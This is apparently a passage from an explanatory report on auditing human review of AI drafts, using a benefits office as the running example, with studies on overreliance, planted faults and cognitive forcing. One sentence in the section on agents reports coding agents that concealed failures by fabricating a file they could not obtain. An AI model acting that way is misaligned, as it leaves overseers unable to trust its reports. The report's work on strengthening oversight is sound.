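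The auditor can find out how long proper review takes by timing a skilled colleague who checks 20 or 30 items thoroughly. If she needs three minutes for each, 600 items take 30 hours, almost a full day's work for four reviewers. The auditor can then compare this with the time the reviewers actually spend. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for times that don't rise when the items get harder. Forty seconds may be enough for a routine renewal, but not for an award with three changes of income. Even a long review time proves little by itself, since a reviewer can leave a letter open without reading it.

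Proper review can take up all the time the AI saved. UK universities and colleges that tried AI marking with support from the sector body Jisc found that it might save academics no time in the long run if they stayed in charge of the marks, according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026). A manager who bought the system to save staff hours therefore has a motive to allow less time than review needs.

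A reviewer also needs something to check the output against. The auditor can take a draft with a known error and look at what the reviewer sees. If the reviewer's screen shows only the letter, she can't discover that the model applied last year's income threshold, however carefully she reads. Adding the model's explanation may not help, because the explanation can repeat the mistake.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. The results here cover the cases in which the model was least confident. One group saw search results and the evidence the assistant had found, but not its verdict. When the model's verdict was right, 79.3 per cent of this group's answers were correct, against 71.3 per cent for raters without the assistant. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to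 chance. Other formats helped most when the model was right and did most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. For the benefits office, this suggests asking whether the screen leads the caseworker to the claimant's payslips or only to a conclusion about them.

### Skill, and seeing a fault without correcting it

The auditor can measure reviewers' skill by having them solve old cases without the AI and check finished drafts that contain mistakes. A reviewer who fails both tests needs training before the auditor checks whether she is paying attention. Even a reviewer who could easily find the right answer may leave a wrong one uncorrected.

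*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise already graded 5 out of 10, then gave their own grade. The researchers told about half of the teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an algorithm had. The 5 was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. A list marked each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, so finding the fair grade took only simple arithmetic.

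Teachers left part of the error in place whether they were told the grade came from a colleague or from an AI. When the 5 was too harsh, their own grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one under the colleague's label and 1.6 points away under the AI label. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the gap under the colleague's label (0.2 points, or 14 per cent, without the adjustment). When the 5 was too generous, the gaps were 1.9 points under the colleague's label and 1.8 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance.

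So these teachers corrected the AI too little when it was too strict, and the experiment gives no sign that they corrected it too much. Reviewers can also overcorrect, as people in Berger and colleagues' datasets did when they rejected correct advice. An audit that looks only for missed faults would not detect this, and a caseworker who rejected every draft would get a perfect score.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. That explanation is doubtful, because in the same paper teachers rated human graders as more able than the algorithm in both situations. The researchers also measured these beliefs after the teachers had chosen their grades. Each teacher graded one exercise, for a fifty-cent donation to charity, and no pupil's future depended on the grade. Teachers marking real work might take more care, or they might be tired from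 marking many scripts.

If the pattern carries over to the benefits office, reviewers are more likely to approve an AI draft that awards too little than the same draft from a colleague. Those errors would cost claimants money and save the office money. The auditor should therefore test both drafts that award too little and drafts that award too much, and report the results separately.

### Authority and blame

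A caseworker may be able to reject a draft but not have time to do so. If rewriting one takes her half an hour, she loses the time she would need for two and a half letters, and her quota is still forty. The auditor can trace the last twenty rejections to see whether the corrected letter went out, whether a manager changed it back, and whether the reviewer missed her target that day. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who approves an output shouldn't also benefit from its approval. For example, a team leader whose bonus depends on the number of letters sent has an incentive to approve letters that should be held back.

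Someone who signs off without the means to disagree still carries the responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, called this position the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Elish argued that a human operator in a complex automated system can end up absorbing the moral and legal blame when the system as a whole fails, whether or not anyone intended it. The Uber safety driver in Arizona is an example. The arrangement protects the people who designed the system or decided how to use it.

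Reviewers can also be negligent, and calling all of them crumple zones would excuse those who are. An audit helps to tell negligent reviewers from those who had no real chance to check. If the caseworker had twelve minutes, the claimant's file and a manager who backed her rejections, and she still signed without reading, she deserves some of the blame. If she had 48 seconds for a check that takes three minutes, most of the blame belongs to whoever set her caseload. Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Whether they can check those changes properly depends on how many each of them has to review.

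### Reading the override rate

A low override rate, like a high approval rate, does not show on its own whether review works, though managers often use override rates as evidence because they are easy to collect. The table gives three imaginary offices, each with 10,000 drafts a year and an override rate of 0.2 per cent.

| Office | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts stopped | Correct drafts rejected | Wrong letters sent |
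|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker model, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Weaker model, reviewers who change wording to taste | 100 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

A high rejection rate is no more reassuring, because reviewers who reject drafts over style will also produce one. The auditor can have a second person check the rejected drafts and count how many were really wrong, which distinguishes the third office from the other two. To distinguish the first office from the second, the auditor needs a test with known faults or an independent check of the approved drafts.

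Changes in how often reviewers disagree with the model are more informative than the rate itself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people disagree less as the hours pass or as the work gets more complicated, which would point to tiredness rather than a better model. A fall over several months is harder to interpret, because the vendor may have improved the model. Comparing mornings with late afternoons under the same version of the model avoids that problem, provided the afternoon cases aren't easier.

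### Planting faults

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a test in which an investigator deliberately makes an AI system underperform, usually by instructing it to make a mistake, and then watches who follows it. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors canaries. The Straits Times describes a similar experiment at Volvo Cars, in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

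Suppose the office plants 20 faults and the caseworkers catch 8. The catch rate is 40 per cent, but with only 20 faults, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 19 to 64 per cent. If the true rate were 19 per cent, the caseworkers would catch 8 or more only one time in 40, and if it were 64 per cent, they would catch 8 or fewer just as rarely. The office can conclude that its review misses many faults, but it can't tell whether the review catches a fifth of them or almost two-thirds.

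| Faults caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–17% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 19–64% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 30–50% |

A test with 20 faults is enough to show that a review step catches almost nothing, but too small to show whether a change has helped. If an office retrains its staff and they then catch 12 of 20 faults instead of 8, the improvement is 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 10-point loss to a 50-point gain. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 40 to 60 per cent, the office would need about 100 faults in each round.

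The office can also use the catch rate to estimate how often the model is wrong, which it couldn't otherwise know. Suppose the caseworkers correct real errors in 40 of 10,000 drafts. If they catch 40 per cent of errors, the model made about 100, and about 60 wrong letters went out. At the two ends of the interval for the catch rate, the model made about 60 errors or about 210, so between about 20 and 170 wrong letters went out.

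This estimate holds only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones. An award of £40,000 a week is so obviously wrong that it tests only basic attention. Real errors from past letters make better material, but somebody found those, so they are probably easier to spot than the ones nobody found, and the test will overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch. The set should also include omissions, such as a missing disability supplement, because nothing on the page alerts the reviewer to them. It should include some correct but unusual drafts too, so that the auditor can count needless rejections.

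Planting too many faults would change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. One caseworker handles about 800 letters in four weeks, of which 8 are wrong. Adding 20 faults would more than triple that number, and she would soon be on guard. Spreading them over five caseworkers and 4,000 letters adds only half a percentage point to the error rate. The result then reflects the performance of the office rather than of any one person, which is usually what the auditor needs. Someone must also stop planted letters that pass review from reaching claimants.

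A missed fault doesn't always mean overreliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* defines a user as over-reliant when she tries to follow AI advice on a problem she would solve better on her own. The auditor can give the same 20 cases, without drafts, to other caseworkers. If they get 18 right while the reviewers catch only 8 of the wrong drafts, the drafts are probably causing the reviewers' errors. If they also get only 8 right, the office lacks skill or time, and trusting the AI less would not help.

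Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers can reuse the data to judge staff. They also warn that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. If catching planted faults earned a bonus, caseworkers would learn what the planted ones look like. An office would reduce both problems by telling staff that tests take place, but not when, and by reporting results only for the whole office.

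The office should repeat the test, because reviewers may do worse after months with a helpful system than in the first week. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared a chatbot that gave instructions, one that gave answers and one that gave both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises the findings. Help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The size of this effect in a real office has yet to be measured, and the office could do so by planting a second round of faults after six months.

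### When the AI acts as well as drafts

Suppose the office replaces its drafting tool with an agent that looks up records, requests missing documents, changes the award and sends the letter. The caseworker now has to judge each step separately before approving it. If she gets 200 approval requests an hour, she has 18 seconds for each.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the oversight they depend on. They start from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is for the rare emergencies she is there to handle. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse because users must pursue their own goal while also judging each step, following a long plan and foreseeing side effects. Users respond by approving prompt after prompt without paying close attention, which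 developers call approval fatigue. As their attention and skill decline, they become worse at overseeing the agent, the one task left to them.

Researchers found that experienced developers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Other researchers found agents that concealed their failures, for example by fabricating a file they couldn't obtain. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary would miss this, so an auditor should compare a sample of summaries with the raw log of actions.

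Much of the remaining evidence comes from studies of chatbots, essay writing and older automation, or from developers' own accounts of boredom. Studies of deskilling have mixed results on whether the loss of skill lasts. To support their central claim, Mitchell and colleagues need an experiment that measures how well the same people catch an agent's faults before and after months of supervising it, but they cite none.

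They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. A tired reviewer approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next reviewer even less careful. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, and Sharma and colleagues' test with a preference model found little effect of this kind.

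Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in a plan that is already running. This shows that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because reading an explanation takes the same attention that agents wear down, and no interface can fix an impossible workload. The further objection that well-aligned agents won't need watching is as strong as the case for deferring to a strong model, but it has the same gap, since approvals don't show how often the agent errs.

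An agent's speed limits what any reviewer can do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that people struggle to monitor systems that work at superhuman speed, especially when several agents interact, and that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail. Close oversight is also expensive and can cancel the advantage of using an agent. To test whether a reviewer can keep up, an auditor can time both the agent and the reviewer. If the agent sends a letter five seconds after drafting it and the caseworker needs a minute to find a mistake, she can't stop it in time. The delay before sending has to be longer than the time she needs.

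### Less human review, no more reversals

The best evidence that review can decline without visible damage comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged.

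| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change nevertheless fell slightly, although by this section's reasoning more faults should have got through. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

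The company doubled its output and lost a good deal of human review, yet these measures detected no sudden drop in quality. The lost reviews may not have been catching much, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same faults. The developers who did review AI-written code may also have been careful. The pull requests they reviewed drew about 9 per cent more human comments than others of similar size by the same author, and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging.

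A reversal is recorded only when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. He and colleagues say that the measure misses defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain, and that growth in the total number of changes dilutes the share reversed. They estimate that, with the AI use of April 2026, each developer produced 80 per cent more pull requests than before and 40 per cent more reversals. The share reversed therefore fell by about a fifth, but customers experience the number of reversals, which rose. Fewer people were also reading the code, so some faults may have gone unnoticed for longer and been left out of the count.

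The company was also unusually well placed, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, and developers chose when to start using AI. Comparing how many planted faults the remaining reviewers, the AI reviewers and the earlier review process each caught would have settled what the reversals can't.

In the benefits office, the nearest equivalent of a reversal is a successful appeal. If caseworkers stopped reading drafts and appeals stayed at four per thousand letters, the manager could reasonably say that errors hadn't jumped. But the appeal rate would leave out every claimant who received too little and never appealed. If reviewers behave like the Greek teachers, they may also be most inclined to let those claimants' drafts through.

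## Choosing a remedy and testing whether it works

If caseworkers catch only 8 of 20 planted faults, the manager could make staff work out each award before they see the draft, redesign the screen, ask for a model that behaves differently, or give everyone fewer letters. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), who reviewed about 50 papers on reliance, warn that remedies can increase overreliance, so she will have to test whichever one she picks.

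| What changes | Example | Harm it can reduce | Time it costs | How people take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The routine | Work out the award, then see the draft | Missed faults, lost skill, displaced input, empty review | Up to ten minutes a letter | They find it more complicated |
| The interface | Links to the payslips behind a figure | Missed faults, empty review | Seconds to half a minute | They like explanations and sources |
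| The model's behaviour | Hints instead of finished answers | Lost skill, displaced input | Varies with the task | Some will prefer finished answers |
| The amount of work | Twenty letters to check instead of forty | Missed faults, empty review | More staff, or letters that nobody reads | Probably welcome |

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Usually they commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Hospitals have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for a similar purpose.

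*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the best-known early support. The study showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it.

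| | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the meals that the AI got wrong, but by only one point overall. People must therefore have done worse on the other three-quarters. The averages imply that they chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time when they saw correct advice immediately, and about 67 per cent of the time under forcing. In general, if a remedy raises accuracy on wrong advice by G points and lowers it on right advice by L points, and the AI is wrong on a share p of tasks, then

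change in accuracy = p × G − (1 − p) × L.

With G = 19 and L = 5, the gains and losses from forcing cancel out when the AI is wrong about 21 per cent of the time. If the AI were wrong once in a hundred tasks, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 5 points. The estimate of L is rough and could be due to chance, but at that error rate a loss of a fifth of a point on right advice would cancel the gain.

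In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system again could easily be chance. The ratings therefore don't clearly support the paper's claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. When the advice was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking chose the best complete swap more often with forcing than without it (11 per cent against 2), while the gain for everyone else was too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient to remove.

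### The physicians' trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine*. In the trial, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half listened and gave their own verdict, then saw the AI's and could change their minds.

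All of them had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, but it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, and its accuracy fell to 60, 50 and then zero per cent in later blocks. In the last block the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture of the sound wave, as a further sign that the system was failing. Afterwards only six people mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Average trust in the AI had fallen only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

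In the last block, physicians in the forcing group classified 52 per cent of the recordings correctly, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's verdict first. With 24 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval for this gap runs from about 2 points in favour of forcing to 27 points against it. Across the whole experiment the groups did about equally well, although the gap between them varied between blocks more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.037). Forcing didn't help these physicians, and it may have hurt them once the AI had failed completely.

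Forcing may have helped with the meals and not with the heart sounds partly because the meal answers were easier to check. Anyone who looked at the photograph again could see the rice that the AI had overlooked, but a faint murmur stays ambiguous however often a physician replays it.

The 96 per cent figure probably mattered too. When a physician who is right three times in four on her own disagrees with an AI that really is right 96 per cent of the time, the AI is right about 89 per cent of the time, so she should accept its answer. The physicians who changed their answers may simply have believed what the researchers told them. Schlicker and colleagues found that the forcing group became less confident in their first answers from block to block, although those answers were no less accurate. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, also report that physicians struggle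 to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

The last block was also an extreme case. There were only two possible verdicts and the AI's was always wrong, so it disagreed with physicians only when their first answer was right. Any physician who changed an answer to match the AI went from right to wrong. The trial doesn't show what forcing does when a reliable AI makes an occasional mistake, which is the situation in the benefits office.

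Forcing did produce a record of how often the trial's physicians and the AI disagreed, but the physicians had no way to use it. If a physician is right three times in four and her mistakes are independent of the AI's, she should disagree with a 96 per cent accurate AI on about 3 recordings in 10. At 50 per cent accuracy she would disagree on 5 in 10, and at zero on 7 or 8. Few people count their disagreements while they work, but software can. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect such failures, because they can monitor many cases at once.

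If the caseworker works out every award before opening the draft, she spends ten minutes on each letter, and the draft saves her little more than typing. An office could instead require this for a random one letter in ten, which would take her about 40 minutes a day. The office would also get a running measure of her unaided skill and of how often she disagrees with the model. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent assessment may help preserve diagnostic skill, but their trial didn't test this.

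A lighter version leaves part of the reasoning to the user. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected short texts. Participants got a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

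### Explanations, sources and warnings

Changing the interface takes less time than changing people's work routine. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested three features of a chatbot's answer with 308 people. They chose obscure factual questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without three clickable sources.

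The table's first two columns of figures show how often participants ended up with the correct answer. The other two apply those results to models that are wrong on 50% and 1% of questions.

| The AI's answer came with | AI right | AI wrong | Average, AI wrong half the time | Average, AI wrong 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 66.7% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 77.6% |
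| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 73.0% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 79.3% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which is why Kim and colleagues associate them with overreliance. But with an accurate model, this effect raises accuracy by 11 points, because most of the answers people accept are right. Sources were the only feature that helped on both right and wrong answers. The best design therefore depends on how often the model errs, and an experiment in which half the answers are wrong can favour a design that an office with a good model shouldn't choose. Most of the pilot group had got these questions wrong, so the participants probably had more to gain from accepting answers than a competent caseworker would.

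Adding sources without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 68 per cent, even though most people never opened a source. People clicked on sources in only about a quarter of the cases where the answer had them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked. If sources affected only the people who clicked, agreement in that group must have fallen by about 36 points. Some participants also treated the absence of links as a warning sign. Sources added about 11 seconds per question when the AI was right and 30 when it was wrong, and Kim and colleagues suggest that people spent the extra time sorting out conflicts between the answer and the links.

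People were also more confident with sources, including when the AI was wrong (5.43 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale). They rated answers with explanations or sources as much better justified. Adding both would therefore raise scores on a satisfaction survey, whether or not they helped anyone catch a mistake.

The third feature was inconsistency. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83 per cent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred only on particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Software could highlight contradictions that occur naturally,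 for example where the award stated in a letter doesn't match the letter's own arithmetic.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two photographs of jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good about as often as it was bad, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group's advice had pink highlighting on the words to which the model had given a low probability. A third group got the reasoning without the final answer.

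On the logic questions, all three remedies made people follow wrong advice less often, but only the reminder reliably improved the balance between following good and bad advice. Highlighting and withholding the answer also seemed to make people follow good advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. None of the remedies improved the balance on the jar task, and none reliably raised accuracy on either task. People took significantly longer when the answer was withheld. The simplest remedy did best, which is a little surprising, but Bo and colleagues doubt the benefit would last, since people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time.

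Their summary measure can also be misleading. It divides the rate at which people follow helpful advice by the rate at which they follow unhelpful advice, counting only cases where they first disagreed with the advice. Suppose a caseworker accepts 75 per cent of the corrections she needs and 60 per cent of the ones that would mislead her, a ratio of 1.25. After a stern warning, she accepts 30 per cent and 20 per cent. The ratio rises to 1.5, but she now rejects 70 per cent of the corrections she needs instead of 25 per cent, so she makes more mistakes overall if the model is nearly always right.

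In the research that Kim and colleagues review, some kinds of wording that express uncertainty help and others don't. In the meal experiment, telling people how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure gave no reliable improvement over an explanation alone. Bo and colleagues' highlighting marked uncertainty about the next word, which isn't the same as uncertainty about the answer. A model may be uncertain whether to write "large" or "big" but confident about the award. Showing the caseworker how often similar drafts have turned out to be wrong would be more useful.

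### When the AI agrees

When a caseworker decides first and then finds that the model agrees, she has a second opinion only if the model drew on information she didn't have. She may feel that she has one even when it didn't. Economists call the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent "correlation neglect".

Suppose a claimant has an even chance of qualifying before anyone looks at the evidence. His payslip favours him by three to one, and a phone call in which he mentions extra shifts counts against him by four to one. Together these give odds of three to four, or about a 43 per cent chance that he qualifies. A model that has read only the payslip predicts that he qualifies. If the caseworker treats this prediction as another three to one in his favour, she counts the payslip twice, gets odds of nine to four, or about 69 per cent, and approves the claim.

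Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, split the effect of AI help into two parts, what the AI adds to the person's knowledge and a penalty for combining the two badly. Help does harm when the penalty is larger. The same team developed the idea further in a paper first named here by its lead author, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, a person who ignores the overlap adds up two scores:

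verdict = own evidence + β × AI's evidence.

The weight β measures how much the person trusts the AI, and 1 is full trust. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. If she ignores the overlap entirely, the AI can make her less accurate than she would be alone only when λ is greater than 1 − β/2. At full trust, this means she already has more than half of the AI's evidence.

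The AI also has to be fairly weak for its help to do harm. Suppose a person is right 76 per cent of the time and gives full weight to an AI that shares 90 per cent of its evidence with her. On Kong and colleagues' formulas, she does better without the AI if it is right less than about 74 per cent of the time, and the AI does better without her if it is right more than about 77 per cent of the time. Working together is best only when the AI's accuracy is between those two figures. The harm is also small. As long as she gives the AI no more than full weight, its help lowers her accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points in this model.

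Kong and colleagues conclude that developers should train AI to supply what people don't already know. They also conclude that organisations should withhold a weak AI's advice, offer a middling AI's advice, and let a strong AI decide alone. They add that some distrust can be useful, because when advice repeats what a person already knows, giving it less weight reduces double-counting.

They then applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 per cent with AI. Workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (β = 0.285), and the data ruled out the possibility that they ignored overlap entirely. Workers using GPT-4o got 85.1 per cent of answers right, while GPT-4o alone got 88.4 per cent. When the two disagreed, workers followed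 GPT-4o 70 per cent of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right followed GPT-4o in 92 per cent of these cases and scored 87.7 per cent overall. With Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model, the same rule did worse than the workers.

The experiment thus gives little sign of the harm that the theory warns about. At that level of trust, the overlap would have to exceed 86 per cent for the AI to do harm, and Kong and colleagues estimated it at 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a case from the theory, in which a radiologist takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. It suggests an interface that shows the model's uncertainty and prompts her to look elsewhere. The measured distrust may also be exaggerated, because Kong and colleagues judged the AI's evidence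 by how often the model got each question right over up to 50 attempts, while the workers saw only one answer.

Overlap is probably much higher in the benefits office, where the caseworker and the model read the same file. A screen that listed the documents behind each draft would let her see whether its agreement with her added any new evidence. The form could also ask her what she knows that isn't in the file, which might preserve some of the human input that drafts displace. No trial has tested either idea yet.

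### Changing how the model behaves

A model can leave more of the work to the user, as the tutor with safeguards did for pupils in Turkey, and developers have written rules on when it should. In the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, whether reliance is acceptable depends largely on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming, but some people do. The constitution also accepts the kind of dependence people have on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and people's trust in it depends on how reliable it is.

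OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, addresses dependence differently. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which is meant to keep its models from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The section is more relevant to a lonely user than to a caseworker.

Anthropic's test doesn't settle her case either. She might reflect carefully and still endorse signing drafts unread, because the errors harm claimants rather than her. The model receives only a file and a request for a letter, which don't show whether anyone will check the result. The office knows whether letters are checked, and it can instruct the model, for example, to leave the final figure blank in one letter in ten.

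Written rules also don't establish how models behave. Anthropic's study found that users tended to approve of potentially disempowering conversations, but this is evidence about outcomes and doesn't directly test whether models follow the rules. An evaluator could test that by sending a model the same hundred requests twice, once unchanged and once with an added sentence such as "I'm new here and want to learn to do this myself". A model that follows the constitution should teach more often in the second set and shouldn't lecture people in the first.

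Chatbots can tell users to check sources without teaching them how. MIT News reports that a participant in the MIT Media Lab's news study said the chatbots stressed checking several sources but "didn't teach me much about exploring the context of the images themselves". Another approach is to adapt AI recommendations to each user. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes an experiment with more than 1,000 people in which researchers did this using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. The adapted recommendations helped people make more accurate decisions.

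### Giving people less to check

If the caseworker has too little time, none of these remedies will help much. The office can hire more people, or it can focus their attention on the drafts most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 30 of her 40 daily drafts are routine and one in 200 of those is wrong, while the other ten are complicated and one in 40 is wrong. The overall error rate is still one in 100.

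If she skims everything and catches a fifth of the errors, about 80 wrong letters go out in a fifty-week year. If she properly checks only the ten complicated drafts and catches four-fifths of their errors, about 50 go out. The checks take 100 minutes a day, and the office can stop claiming that a person has reviewed the other 30.

This works only if the office can tell which drafts are risky. If the model makes its worst mistakes on letters that look routine, concentrating checks on the others makes things worse, so the office would still need to check a random sample of the routine letters. The arrangement also does little for skill or human input in the letters that nobody reads, and it isn't an option where the law requires a person to decide each case.

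### A protocol for testing a remedy

The following steps fit the benefits office and could be adapted to a clinic, a school or a software team.

1. Before starting, write down which harm the remedy should reduce and how large an improvement would justify its cost.
2. Choose some teams at random to start the remedy a few months before the others, and keep the same version of the model throughout.
3. Plant wrong drafts among the real ones, along with correct drafts that look unusual. Record the follow rate separately for right and wrong drafts.
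4. Have some caseworkers do the same cases without the model, and score the model's drafts alone.
5. After three months, give everyone old cases to work out unaided.
6. Ask caseworkers for their own view of a sample of cases before they see the draft, then check whether the finished letters reflect it. Count the letters that include something the caseworker knew and the file didn't.
7. Record the minutes spent on each letter and ask staff what they think of the change. Repeat the planted drafts after six months, once the novelty has worn off.

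The comparisons in step 4 follow from two standards that Schlicker and colleagues propose for successful oversight. People with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. An office that measures only how people perform with AI can't apply either standard.

Asking staff how much they rely on the model cannot replace step 3. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but their ratings explained only 18 per cent of the differences between people. They also made less use of the evidence they had. Results should be reported separately for different kinds of staff, because Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs helped some people more than others.

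The table gives imaginary results for a year with 10,000 letters, of which the model gets 100 wrong. The remedy is to work out every award before seeing the draft.

| | Old routine | Award first |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted | 99% | 96% |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 80% | 60% |
| Old cases solved without the model | 70% | 78% |
| Letters with something that wasn't in the file | 5% | 4% |
| Minutes per letter | 2 | 8 |

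The remedy stops 20 more wrong letters and improves caseworkers' unaided skill. It also makes them reject about 300 more correct drafts, and 100 fewer letters include something that only the caseworker knew, perhaps because she now spends her time on arithmetic instead of on the phone. The extra checking takes 1,000 hours, and rewriting the rejected drafts takes about 150 more at half an hour each. Counting only the wrong letters it stops, the remedy takes more than 57 hours of work per letter. Whether the gain in skill justifies the extra work and the lost information depends on how often the office expects to need that skill. The manager could next try the remedy on one letter in ten to see how much of the gain remains with a tenth of the extra work.
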